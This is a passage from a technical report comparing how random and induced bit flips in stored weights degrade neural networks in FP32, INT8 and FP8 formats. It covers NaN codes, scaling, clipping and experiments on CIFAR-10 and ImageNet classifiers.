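Stutz and colleagues measured a larger version of this effect by comparing one scale factor for a whole network with one per layer. They used an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million weights and averaged the test error over 50 random sets of flips. They then changed other details of the quantisation one at a time, with each row of the table keeping the changes above it:

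| Quantisation | Error without flips | BER 0.05% | BER 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale factor for the network | 4.6% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| One per layer | 4.4% | 5.5% | 24.8% |
| Range fitted to each layer's minimum and maximum | 4.4% | 6.5% | 40.8% |
| Unsigned codes, 0 to 255 | 4.4% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| Rounding to the nearest code | 4.3% | 5.1% | 11.3% |

Random guessing would give an error of 90%. When all layers share a single scale factor, the layer with the widest range sets the step size for the others. A bit flip can then give a weight in a narrow-range layer a value many times larger than any of the weights around it. Testing only the fault-free models would show almost no difference between the five schemes.

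The error under bit flips also depends on how weights are encoded and converted to integers. Fitting the range to each layer's minimum and maximum makes the steps smaller, but it raised the error at a BER of 0.5% from 24.8% to 40.8%. Stutz and colleagues attribute this increase to the signed codes, because the top bit no longer matches the weight's sign when the range is asymmetric. Switching to unsigned codes reduced the error to 17.0%. A top-bit flip changes the code by 128 steps in either encoding, so the size of the flip alone cannot explain the improvement. The last change replaced a conversion that drops the fraction, and it reduced the error much more with bit flips than without them.

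Clipping, which limits how large weights can grow during training, further reduces the error caused by bit flips. At a bit error rate of 1%, limiting the weights to ±0.1 cut the average test error from 32.1% to 8.9%, while the error without flips rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Tightening the limit to ±0.05 lowered the error under flips to 7.2% but raised the error without flips to 5.4%.

Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping makes a network more robust to bit flips by making it use more of its weights. Smaller quantization steps alone don't explain the effect, because shrinking every weight by the same factor shrinks the flips and the correct sums equally, and the labels usually stay the same. Training favors confident predictions, which need large differences between class scores. When no weight can be large, the network has to build those differences from many weights, so each one matters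 less. They tested this by training with a target confidence of 90% instead of 100%, which requires smaller differences. With weights limited to ±0.15, the error at a bit error rate of 1% then rose from 13.1% to 29.4%, almost as high as without clipping.

A model that is already trained can benefit too. Rahaman and Bhunia (*LEAN*, 2026) took a trained ResNet-18, another CIFAR-10 classifier, and fine-tuned it for ten epochs (passes over the training data) with a penalty on weights beyond the 99th percentile of their layer. This halved the average step and left accuracy at 95.1%. They then flipped bit 7, one weight at a time, in the 1,000 weights they expected to be most sensitive. For the worst 100, the average increase in loss (the error measure that training minimises) fell from 0.031 to 0.012. The same flip in 1,000 random weights caused no measurable change in any of their models, even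 before the penalty.

The penalty can shrink a layer's quantization steps by at most the ratio of its largest weight to its 99th percentile, so it helps less when the outliers are small. In the network's first layer, that ratio was only 1.7. Even with a second penalty added to lower the sensitivity of individual weights, the layer kept 92% of its most sensitive ones. Its weights have an unusually wide influence because every image passes through that layer.

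### Whether quantisation amplifies flips

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) states that quantisation amplifies the impact of bit flips, because a flip causes a larger numerical change when a weight has fewer bits. Most other researchers say the opposite, but they are talking about different flips. Yao and colleagues describe quantised networks as more robust to single flips because the format limits the range of values, and Weng and colleagues make the same point about fixed-point weights.

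Karamat and colleagues are right about the typical flip. For the weight of 0.02, the median change is about 0.0001 in FP32 and about 0.05 in INT8, some 500 times as much. Of the 32 possible FP32 flips, 22 change the weight less than any INT8 flip does. But the largest possible change is 6.8 × 10^36 in FP32 and 0.5 in INT8.

The largest change a flip can cause matters more for accuracy. A change of 0.0001 in one weight has no effect, and dilution usually makes a change of 0.05 harmless too, so the factor of 500 between them makes very little difference to the INT8 model's accuracy. FP32 models lose accuracy because of the rare flips in bit 30. The share of flips that cause trouble is a poor guide here. In the 2019 baseline digit classifier, about one FP32 flip in 63 reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. Yao and colleagues saw an observable loss from about one flip in 100 in quantised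 weights. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because an observable loss can be far smaller than a tenth.

INT8's larger typical error per flip does matter when enough bits flip. At a BER of 0.5%, the classifier in the table above has about 220,000 flipped bits, and their combined error raises its test error to between 11% and 91%. But FP32 would not help at that rate, because the same network would have about 27,000 flips in bit 30 alone.

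The experiments of Karamat and colleagues do not test their claim about amplification, because they used only 8-bit language models, with no FP32 version for comparison, and chose the flips for their effect. The results show that an INT8 language model can fail badly under chosen flips, which is compatible with a bound on each weight's error.

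## FP8 weights: bounded values and the NaN code

An FP8 weight has an exponent, like an FP32 weight, and usually a scale factor, like an INT8 weight. The scale factor prevents exponent bit flips from causing the kind of damage they cause in FP32. But FP8 also has NaN (not a number) codes, and a random flip can turn an ordinary weight into one.

### The special codes

Micikevicius and colleagues set out the codes in 2022. A year later, the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, adopted them as a specification. The *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023) gives the same values as the original paper. In the table, S is the sign bit and can be 0 or 1.

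| | E4M3 | E5M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest finite value | S 1111 110 = 448 | S 11110 11 = 57,344 |
| Infinity | none | S 11111 00 |
| NaN | S 1111 111 | S 11111 01, 10 and 11 |
| Zero | S 0000 000 | S 00000 00 |
| Codes that are not finite | 2 of 256 | 8 of 256 |

E5M2 follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which reserves every code with an all-ones exponent for infinity and NaN. In E4M3 the same rule would use up 16 of the 256 codes and leave 240 as the largest number. Micikevicius and colleagues therefore dropped infinity and kept a single NaN pattern for each sign, which added seven magnitudes: 256, 288, 320, 352, 384, 416 and 448. They decided against keeping only one zero and one NaN, which would have added 480 as well, because some software sorts floating-point numbers by comparing their bits as integers, which requires the positive and negative codes to mirror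 each other.

Converting a number that is too large for E4M3 gives either 448 or NaN, depending on a setting. Absmax scaling keeps every weight within range, so a group of ordinary weights contains no NaN after conversion. Any NaN that appears later comes from a fault, so a simple scan for NaN can find faults of this kind.

### Flips that leave the weight finite

The example weight of 0.02, in a group whose largest weight is 0.5, has the E4M3 code 0 1011 001, which represents 18. The scale factor is 0.5/448, and the eight possible flips are:

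| Flipped bit | Effect | Code represents | Weight becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (sign) | negates | −18 | −0.0201 |
| 6 | ÷ 2^8 | 0.0703 | 0.00008 |
| 5 | × 2^4 | 288 | 0.321 |
| 4 | ÷ 2^2 | 4.5 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | ÷ 2 | 9 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | adds 8 | 26 | 0.0290 |
| 1 | adds 4 | 22 | 0.0246 |
| 0 | subtracts 2 | 16 | 0.0179 |

Exponent flips multiply or divide the weight as they do in FP32, but the result cannot exceed 448 in magnitude. Absmax scaling maps the largest weight in the group to 448, so no number of flips can make a weight larger in magnitude than the largest intact one, unless the result is NaN. The INT8 bound is slightly looser because it allows an excess of one step.

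Some software restricts scale factors to powers of two because multiplying by them takes little compute. After scaling, the largest weight is between 224 and 448, so a corrupted weight can be up to twice as large as the largest intact one.

A flip that leaves an FP8 weight finite typically causes a smaller error than a flip in INT8. For weights with a bell-shaped distribution whose largest value is 4.9 standard deviations from zero, the root-mean-square change from a random finite flip is about 0.26 of the largest weight, compared with 0.41 in INT8. The 0.26 figure and the NaN probabilities below are this report's own estimates, not published measurements. The difference comes mostly from the small weights, because the error from an E4M3 sign or mantissa flip shrinks with the weight, while the error from an INT8 flip does not. Large sums dilute the finite errors as they do in INT8, so NaN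 is the main reason to expect E4M3 models to fail where INT8 models keep working.

### Seven values one flip away from NaN

The NaN code has ones in all seven bits below the sign. A single flip can produce NaN only from a code with six ones and one zero in those bits. Each sign has seven such codes, and only one of the eight possible flips in each gives NaN.

The table lists them and the weight each one represents in the example group. The last column gives the share of normally distributed weights that round to that magnitude, again assuming the largest weight lies at 4.9 standard deviations. That is about the average for the largest of 600,000 such weights.

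| Magnitude | Exponent and mantissa | Bit that makes it NaN | Weight in the example group | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 1111 110 | 0 | 0.5 | under 0.001% |
| 416 | 1111 101 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.001% |
| 352 | 1111 011 | 2 | 0.393 | 0.02% |
| 240 | 1110 111 | 3 | 0.268 | 0.45% |
| 120 | 1101 111 | 4 | 0.134 | 2.95% |
| 30 | 1011 111 | 5 | 0.033 | 1.65% |
| 1.875 | 0111 111 | 6 | 0.0021 | 0.11% |

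The share for 120, for example, can be calculated from a normal distribution. The largest weight is 448 after scaling and lies 4.9 standard deviations from zero, so one standard deviation is 448/4.9, or 91.4. E4M3 numbers between 64 and 128 are 8 apart, so everything from 116 to 124 rounds to 120. That range is 1.27 to 1.36 standard deviations from zero and contains 2.95% of the distribution, counting both signs.

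The shares add up to 5.2%, so about one weight in 19 would become NaN if one particular bit flipped. Only one of the eight bits in such a weight has this effect, so the chance that a random flip produces a NaN is 5.2% divided by 8, or 0.65%, which is about one flip in 154. If the flips are independent, the chance of at least one NaN is 6% after ten flips, 48% after a hundred, and 96% after five hundred.

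The chance that a flip produces a NaN doesn't depend on model size, but a larger model receives more flips at a fixed bit error rate (BER). A language model with 7 billion E4M3 weights stores them in 56 billion bits. At a BER of one in a billion, it receives about 56 flips, and the chance of at least one NaN is about 30%.

Flipping a low mantissa bit is harmless in FP32 but can produce NaN in E4M3. The largest weight in a group always has the code for 448, and flipping its lowest bit gives NaN. No single bit flip can turn the example's 0.02 into NaN, but a flip can turn a neighbouring weight of 0.033 into NaN.

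### What the scale factor does to the risk

The estimate depends on where the weights fall among the codes, and the scale factor decides that. If each channel has its own scale factor, the groups are smaller, and the largest weight in a small group is less extreme. More weights then sit near the top of the range, where most of the exposed values are. A large outlier has the opposite effect, because it pushes the other weights down towards zero. The same calculation for three kinds of group gives:

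| Largest weight | Example | Exposed weights | Flips that make a NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 standard deviations | a channel of about 600 weights | 7.4% | 0.92% |
| 4.9 standard deviations | an array of about 600,000 weights | 5.2% | 0.65% |
| 10 standard deviations | an array with an outlier | 3.5% | 0.43% |

The risk varies by about a factor of two across quite different groups. When there are outliers, per-channel scaling limits the damage from flips that leave a weight finite, as it does in INT8, but it makes NaN somewhat more likely.

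Leaving out the scale factor altogether has a much larger effect. The smallest magnitude that a single bit flip can turn into NaN is 1.875, and a weight must have a magnitude of at least 1.8125 to round to it. Trained weights nearly always have magnitudes below 1, so without scaling a single flip almost never turns one into NaN.

Unscaled weights lose the bound. The example weight is stored as 0 0001 010, which represents 0.0195, and flipping bit 6 multiplies it by 256 to give 5. The same flip turns the group's largest weight, 0.5, into 128. These errors are large, but far smaller than the 10^36 that FP32 can reach. Haripriya and Tudu's results for E4M11, which has the same multiplier, suggest that a network can often survive a 256-fold increase in a weight. But they tested only small image classifiers, and such an increase is far worse for a weight near the top of the group than for one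 near 0.02.

Unscaled E4M3 is a realistic choice for some models. Micikevicius and colleagues converted the inputs of the matrix multiplications in a language model with 1.3 billion weights to E4M3 without scale factors, and several exponent biases between 7 and 10 matched the quality of the 16-bit original. Raising the bias by one has the same effect as doubling the weights before conversion. Raising it from 7 to 10 therefore lowers the smallest exposed weight by a factor of eight, from 1.875 to about 0.23, and some trained weights are that large.

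### The same count for E5M2

E5M2 uses its all-ones exponent for one infinity and three NaN patterns per sign. If a weight's exponent field contains exactly one zero, flipping that bit produces an infinity or a NaN, whatever the mantissa. These weights have magnitudes of 1 to 1.75, 256 to 448, 4,096 to 7,168, 16,384 to 28,672 or 32,768 to 57,344.

Mapping the largest weight, at 4.9 standard deviations, to 57,344 makes one standard deviation about 11,700. Two of the five ranges then cover a large part of the bell curve, with about 23% of the weights rounding to values between 4,096 and 7,168 and another 18% to values between 16,384 and 28,672. In total, 44% of the weights are exposed, and about 5.5% of random flips give a non-finite code (3.8% NaN and 1.7% infinity). Infinity is little better than NaN, because an infinite weight multiplied by a zero input gives NaN.

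A bit flip is thus about eight times as likely to turn a weight into a special code in E5M2 as in E4M3. The difference comes from E5M2 reserving its whole top exponent for special codes, not from its extra exponent bit. *Adding LLVM-IR-style floating-point literals to MLIR*, a proposal for a compiler project, lists another version of E4M3 that follows the IEEE convention and also reserves the whole top exponent. Under the same assumptions, 45% of its weights are exposed and 5.6% of flips make a NaN or an infinity, almost the same as in E5M2. The designers of the OCP version of E4M3 gave up infinity to gain range, which also removed nearly nine-tenths of the risk.

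In OCP's smaller formats, a bit flip cannot turn a weight into NaN. Lemieux and Overton (2026) note in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* that the 6-bit and 4-bit formats have no NaN or infinity, although the scale factor shared by a block of such weights does have a NaN code.

### Formats that put NaN at negative zero

Ordinary floating point has two zeros, +0 and −0, which differ only in the sign bit. Some FP8 formats use the code for −0 as their only NaN, which frees the all-ones codes for other uses. AMD, Graphcore and Qualcomm proposed a family of such formats, and Graphcore's C600 and one generation of AMD chips implemented it. In software, the types are named E4M3FNUZ and E5M2FNUZ. *Float stored in 8 bits*, part of the documentation for the common model file format ONNX, explains that FN types have NaN but no infinity and UZ types have no negative zero. *RFC: Adding the AMD/GraphCore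 float8 formats*, the proposal to support them in the LLVM compiler, gives the NaN code as 10000000 and says that this choice leaves more of the 256 codes for useful numbers.

IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026), a draft standard from its P3109 working group, also puts NaN at the negative-zero code in every signed format. Lemieux and Overton, who both belong to the group, expect IEEE to approve the standard in 2027.

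E4M3FNUZ, whose largest value is 240, assigns NaN to a different code, so different codes are one flip away from it. These are zero and the seven negative codes with a single 1 below the sign bit, which represent −1, −1/16, −1/64, −1/128, −1/256, −1/512 and −1/1024. Even −1 is less than half a percent of the group's largest weight in magnitude. Very few weights in a bell-shaped distribution round to any of these values, and only about one in 9,000 random flips makes a NaN. For an ordinary dense model, a random flip is about 60 times less likely to make a NaN in E4M3FNUZ than in OCP's E4M3.

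The reverse is true for a pruned model. A zero weight is stored as 00000000, and flipping its sign bit gives the NaN code. If pruning has set half of a model's weights to zero and the zeros are still in memory, one random flip in 16 (6.25%) hits the sign bit of a zero and produces NaN. This is ten times the rate for a dense model in OCP's E4M3. Storing only the nonzero weights and their positions avoids this.

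In OCP's E4M3, the zeros are the safest weights in the model. A sign flip turns +0 into −0, which behaves the same in a sum, and the worst other flip changes the stored value to 2, or 0.4% of the largest weight. Pruning adds zeros, so it is quite safe in this format but a liability in another FP8 format with the same number of exponent and mantissa bits.

The P3109 draft also includes versions with infinities. The 8-bit version closest to E4M3 puts them at the all-ones codes, where OCP E4M3 has NaN. With absmax scaling, the same seven positions are exposed, with the same 0.65% chance, but the flip produces an infinity instead of NaN. The finite version has no special codes there and behaves like E4M3FNUZ.

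### From one NaN weight to a wrong answer

The OCP specification defines the NaN codes but not the arithmetic on FP8 numbers. In practice, chips multiply FP8 inputs and add the products in a wider format, usually FP32, where IEEE 754 applies. Lemieux and Overton explain that the standard requires any operation on a NaN to give a NaN, since otherwise an invalid calculation might go unnoticed.

Suppose a unit has one NaN weight, that weight's input is 0.5, and the unit's other products add up to 1.2. NaN times 0.5 is NaN, and NaN plus 1.2 is NaN, however many other inputs there are. NaN times zero is also NaN, so the unit's sum is NaN for every image. A convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights across the whole image, so one NaN weight makes a whole output channel NaN.

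What happens next depends on the activation function and on how someone wrote it. There are two obvious ways to program ReLU:

- If the sum is greater than zero, return the sum, otherwise return zero.
- If the sum is less than zero, return zero, otherwise return the sum.

The two versions give the same results for ordinary numbers. But NaN is neither greater nor less than anything, so both tests fail, and the first version returns zero while the second returns NaN. Operations that pick the larger of two numbers can differ in the same way. The P3109 draft lists both a Maximum and a MaximumNumber. In IEEE 754, on which the draft builds, the operation named maximum returns NaN if either input is NaN, while maximumNumber returns the input that is a number.

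If the ReLU returns zero, the model loses one unit or channel, which usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

If the ReLU returns NaN, every unit in the next fully connected layer receives a NaN input, so its sum becomes NaN. An ordinary convolutional layer also combines all the channels of the previous layer, so its outputs become NaN too. After that one layer, the entire network is corrupted. Converting the activations back to FP8 between layers doesn't stop this, because even the setting that replaces overlarge values with 448 leaves NaN unchanged. A negative sign makes many of FP32's bit-30 flips harmless, but it doesn't protect against NaN.

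Many language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. These functions multiply the sum by a function of itself, so a NaN passes through unless the software checks for it.

The classifier's software chooses the class with the highest score. A typical program starts with the first class and compares each later score with the best so far. If all ten scores are NaN, none of these comparisons succeeds, so the program returns the first class. Some programs instead treat NaN as higher than any number and return the first NaN they find, which is again the first class. Either way, the model gives every image the same label and is right about a tenth of the time, as with a huge FP32 weight. The five E4M3 models that collapsed in Sateesan and Dushku's tests all had NaN weights and almost exactly this accuracy.

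The effect of a NaN weight in the last layer also depends on the software. The weight makes only one of the ten scores NaN, say the score for class 5. A program that compares scores one after another skips the NaN, so the model never answers "class 5" and loses about a tenth of its accuracy. A program that ranks NaN highest answers "class 5" every time, and accuracy falls to 10%. If the program first converts the scores to probabilities, it divides each by a total that includes the NaN, so all ten become NaN.

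The 0.65% is therefore the chance that a flip creates a NaN. It is close to the chance that a flip ruins the model only for software that passes NaN on, and a test of one software library may not predict how the same weights behave in another.

Faults during FP8 training show a similar division between small errors and outright failure. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated a permanent defect in one GPU of a cluster while training small GPT-2 language models from scratch, with 7,664 runs in total. For the smaller of two models, the results were:

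| Training format | Crashed | Finished with altered quality |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% |

Tyagi and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and counted a run as altered if its perplexity changed by more than 1%. The rest of the runs were practically unaffected. With FP8, a run almost always recovered or crashed. They attribute this to the format's narrow range, in which a fault either harmlessly reaches the maximum value or triggers NaN. They rank FP8 as the most resilient of the three formats because its final perplexities were the least spread out. But a crashed run has no valid final perplexity, and FP8 had by far the most crashes.

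The percentages are weak evidence about stored weights because these faults hit activations and gradients during training, when the software could skip an update if the loss became NaN. A deployed model with a NaN weight has no such recovery step.

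## FP32, INT8 and FP8 compared under the same faults

Given their bit layouts, the three formats should behave differently under random flips. An FP32 model should fail when a harmful flip lands in bit 30, an FP8 model should keep working until a flip creates a NaN, and an INT8 model should be barely affected by a few hundred flips. Sateesan and Dushku tested all three formats on the same network in September 2026. Their study was mainly about a behavioural monitor, but its accuracy figures allow a direct comparison of the formats.

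### One classifier in four formats

The network sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The first three layers are convolutional and have 32, 64 and 128 channels, and the last two are fully connected. If the filters are the usual 3 × 3, the convolutional layers hold about 93,000 of the roughly 600,000 weights, so most random flips land in the fully connected layers. Without flips, the network labels 84.0% of the test images correctly with FP32 weights and 83.75% with E4M3 weights.

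The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, along three random sequences of bit flips in each format. A negative number is a small gain in accuracy. Each letter stands for a random seed, and the same seed hits different weights in FP32 and FP8.

| Flips | FP32, A | FP32, B | FP32, C | FP8, A | FP8, B | FP8, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
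| 50 | 49.6 | 72.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 49.6 | 72.7 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 49.6 | 73.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 73.8 |
| 500 | 61.8 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

Ten of the 18 FP32 models lost between 49.6 and 73.7 points, and five of the 18 FP8 models lost 73.8. No model in either format lost between 0.2 and 49.6 points, so any threshold for harmful corruption in that range gives the same counts.

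Sateesan and Dushku also flipped bits in INT8 and INT4 versions of the network. They report negligible losses even at 500 flips but give no figures. They left both formats out of the monitor's tests because there were too few harmful cases to detect.

An FP8 model whose accuracy drops 73.8 points from 83.75% ends at 9.95%, which is chance level for ten classes. Every harmful FP8 model contained NaN weights, so NaN evidently passed through the software's ReLU layers.

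The FP32 failures were less uniform. In sequence A, the model still labelled 34.4% of the images correctly after 50 flips. A single huge weight could cause this if its input were above zero for about two-thirds of the images. The model would then be right for 10% of those images and 84% of the others, or about 35% overall. The monitor marked 67% of that model's inferences as abnormal, which fits this explanation. A NaN weight could not cause this partial failure, because even an input of zero gives NaN.

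### Predictions and results

For FP32, the best available rate comes from the 2019 digit classifier of Hong and colleagues, in which about one flip in 63 was harmful. For E4M3 with absmax scaling, the estimate is that 0.65% of flips create a NaN, or one in 154. If the flips are independent, these rates give the chance that a model has collapsed after a given number of flips:

| Flips | FP32 predicted | FP32 observed | FP8 predicted | FP8 observed |
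|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 of 3 | 0.65% | 0 of 3 |
| 10 | 15% | 1 of 3 | 6% | 0 of 3 |
| 50 | 55% | 2 of 3 | 28% | 0 of 3 |
| 100 | 80% | 2 of 3 | 48% | 1 of 3 |
| 200 | 96% | 2 of 3 | 73% | 1 of 3 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 3 of 3 | 96% | 3 of 3 |

The FP8 results agree well with the estimated rate of one in 154. At that rate, the first NaN should appear after 154 flips on average. In the experiment it appeared between 50 and 100 flips in sequence A, between 100 and 200 in C, and between 200 and 500 in B. But these results are also compatible with any rate from roughly one in 700 to one in 65, so three sequences are too few to show, for example, whether the network had one scale factor per layer or one per channel.

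Sateesan and Dushku don't say whether or how they scaled the FP8 weights, but they almost certainly used a scale factor. Without one, a single flip almost never turns a trained weight into NaN, yet all three sequences had produced a NaN by 500 flips. The results also fit the other versions of E4M3 badly. If NaN sat at the negative-zero code, the chance of all three models collapsing by 500 flips would be about one in 6,000. If the format reserved its whole top exponent for special codes, the chance of all three surviving 50 flips would be about the same.

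The most informative FP32 result is sequence C, in which the model lost no accuracy after 200 flips. On average, 200 random flips hit bit 30 about six times, and the chance that they all miss it is 0.2%. Several weights in this model had therefore almost certainly grown to around 10^36 without affecting its accuracy. This supports the 2019 finding that about half of all bit-30 flips are harmless. If one flip in 63 were harmful, a sequence of 200 flips would do no harm about 4% of the time, and at least one of three sequences would do no harm about 12% of the time. Either sequence C was harmless by chance, or flips are somewhat less harmful in this network than in the digit classifier.

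The INT8 result also matched the prediction from its bound. About 62 of the 500 flips would have hit bit 7, each changing one weight by roughly the size of the largest weight in its group. Stutz and colleagues found that an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier with one scale factor per layer lost only 1.1 points of accuracy at a bit error rate (BER) about five times as high.

The expected-error formulas would have ranked the two 8-bit formats in the wrong order. Bacellar and colleagues exclude NaN and infinity from their floating-point formula to keep the mathematics tractable. The remaining finite errors are usually smaller in scaled E4M3 than in INT8, so comparing average squared errors would favour FP8. In the experiment, however, FP8 models collapsed while INT8 models did not, and every FP8 collapse involved NaN, which the formula excludes.

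### Weak points of the experiment

Each model in a sequence keeps the earlier flips, so one flip can damage several models. In FP32 sequence B, a flip before the tenth ruined the model and every later one in the sequence, which accounts for at least three of the ten harmful FP32 models. The totals of ten for FP32 and five for FP8 therefore don't mean that FP32 is twice as fragile.

FP8 sequence A is harder to explain. It collapsed at 100 flips, worked normally at 200 and collapsed again at 500. If the flips accumulate, the NaN weight should still have been there at 200. A later flip could have turned it back into an ordinary number, but the chance that any of the next 100 flips hit that weight is only about one in 6,000. A misprint in the accuracy figure is also unlikely, because the monitor's flag rate for that model was normal too. Perhaps the program drew new flip positions for each FP8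 model instead of adding to the earlier ones, which would make the FP8 models more independent than the paper claims. Sateesan and Dushku do not comment on the recovery.

If the model at 200 flips should have contained the earlier NaN, the observed count there would be two of three, closer to the predicted 73%. If the collapse at 100 flips was the mistake, the count at 100 would be zero. The estimate fits either version, mainly because there are too few sequences to contradict it.

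Sateesan and Dushku acknowledge that they tested only random faults in the FP32 and E4M3 weights of a single CIFAR-10 network. They leave other architectures, other formats and deliberately chosen bit flips to future work.

### Equal flips or equal bit error rates

The experiment gave every format the same number of flips, not the same BER. The fair comparison depends on the source of the flips. Radiation and low supply voltage give every stored bit a similar chance of flipping, so a model with a quarter of the bits receives about a quarter of the flips. An engineer choosing a format for those conditions should compare models at equal BER. Equal counts make more sense for an attacker who can cause only a limited number of flips, regardless of the model's size.

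A bit flip is about 2.4 times as likely to be harmful in FP32 (one in 63) as in E4M3 (one in 154). At the same bit error rate (BER), FP32 also has four times as many flips, so it has about ten times as many harmful ones.

The experiment contains one pair of measurements at equal BER, 200 flips in FP32 and 50 in FP8, which both give 1.0 × 10^−5. At that BER, two of the three FP32 models and none of the FP8 models had collapsed, compared with predicted collapse rates of 96% and 28%. INT8 did better than FP32 even at equal flip counts, so its advantage holds whether the formats are compared by count or by BER.

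### Floating point without its worst bit

Another experiment seems to show the opposite order. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* injected random flips into four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It tested FP32, FP16 and an 8-bit fixed-point format with evenly spaced values from −2 to just under 2. It used a BER of 10^−3 for the floating-point models but only 10^−4 for the 8-bit models, because they failed more often at the higher rate.

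However, the floating-point models had a major advantage, because the study assumes that their top exponent bit never flips. Without that assumption, they could not have worked at this fault rate, since the top exponent bit (bit 30) would have flipped in about one FP32 weight in a thousand.

The study's own proposal is to multiply each layer's weights by a constant before storing them and to divide by it after reading them back. Errors from flips shrink in the division, while the intact weights return to their original values. The constant sets the size of the layer's largest stored weight. These are the accuracies for ResNet50, averaged over ten random sets of flips:

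| Format | BER | Flips per 1,000 weights | No flips | Largest weight stored as 1 | Largest weight stored as about 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, top exponent bit safe | 10^−3 | 32 | 76.2% | 4.8% | 53.8% |
| FP16, top exponent bit safe | 10^−3 | 16 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 59.9% |
| 8-bit fixed point | 10^−4 | 0.8 | 72.3% | 14.4% | 68.8% |

All three formats improve for the same reason. A floating-point weight whose top exponent bit stays 0 remains below 2 in magnitude whatever happens to its other bits, and the fixed-point format can't go beyond 2 either. A corrupted weight can therefore be twice as large as the largest intact weight if that weight is 1, but can hardly exceed it if it is about 2. Doubling the stored weights again would make things worse, because the fixed-point values would overflow and the larger floating-point weights would have a 1 in the top exponent bit.

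For the 8-bit format, storing the largest weight as about 2 is practically the same as absmax scaling. The rise from 14.4% to 68.8% therefore shows how much accuracy an 8-bit model can lose when its weights use only half of the available codes. DenseNet169 and ResNet18 improved similarly. AlexNet recovered only to between 32% and 38% in the three formats, compared with a little over 50% without flips.

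Protecting the top exponent bit need not add much overhead. Only two weights in all four networks lay outside the range from −2 to 2. Software can clip such weights or store their positions separately, then treat the bit as 0 regardless of what it reads from memory. An FP32 model protected this way can tolerate far more flips than an unprotected one, but it still takes four times the memory of an 8-bit model.

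The range of an integer format also matters more than its number of bits. In *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation* (2020), Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues flipped single weight bits in LeNet-5, a small handwritten-digit classifier whose weights all lie between −0.6 and 0.6. They called a fault unsafe if it changed the predicted digit or moved the model's confidence in it by more than 5%. In FP32, all the unsafe faults were in the eight exponent bits.

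They then tried fixed-point formats with different numbers of integer bits, the bits that represent 1, 2, 4 and so on. In the first layer, a 32-bit format with 15 integer bits had about 12 times FP32's rate of unsafe faults, and a 16-bit format with seven integer bits had about eight times FP32's rate. A 10-bit format with one integer bit had a sixth of FP32's rate. Fault-free weights never reach the thousands, but a flip in a high integer bit can produce values that large. Absmax scaling avoids this problem by fitting the codes to the weights, so the results for INT8 with absmax scaling do not apply to every integer format.

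Using fewer bits does not always lower the unsafe rate. A 6-bit format with one integer bit had about three times the unsafe rate of the 10-bit format, but still a lower rate than FP32.

### An electromagnetic pulse on real memory

These experiments all simulated the flips, whereas Breier and colleagues caused real ones in a memory chip that held part of a model's weights. They took four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) in FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4, and split each model's weights into pieces of 4 MB, the capacity of the chip. They loaded one piece at a time, fired a single pulse and read the memory back. They then ran the model on an ordinary GPU with that piece damaged and the rest intact. They tested the resulting 352 corrupted models on 4,096 images, with random guessing expected to be right 0.1% of the time.

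The average BER in the damaged piece was 6.0% for FP32, 6.1% for FP16, 7.5% for INT8 and 6.2% for INT4. These rates are hundreds of times as high as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The errors were far from uniform, because the pulse overwrote whole rows of memory with the same byte, often 11111110. Repeated pulses at the same place produced the same pattern for days.

Nearly all the floating-point models fell to chance level. On average, 1.27% of the FP32 weights in a damaged piece, or about 13,000 weights, became NaN, and others reached 10^38. Only 0.10% of the FP16 weights became NaN, but that was enough to cause this drop. Simulations usually show a different failure, in which a single flip turns a small FP32 weight into a huge but finite number. An FP32 weight of ordinary size needs several flipped bits to become NaN, but the pulse often changed a whole byte at once.

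The integer models did better, but many of them failed too. The table shows the accuracy after damage to a piece near the front, middle or back of the network:

| Model | Format | Pieces | No faults | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | INT8 | 3 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34 | INT8 | 6 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | INT8 | 7 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
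| ResNet-50 | INT4 | 4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11 | FP32 | 127 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11 | FP16 | 64 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11 | INT8 | 32 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11 | INT4 | 16 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

Breier and colleagues leave out the other models, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in INT4, because accuracy was too low no matter where the damage was. The only good floating-point result, for the back of VGG-11 in FP16, comes from a final piece of only 1.4 MB.

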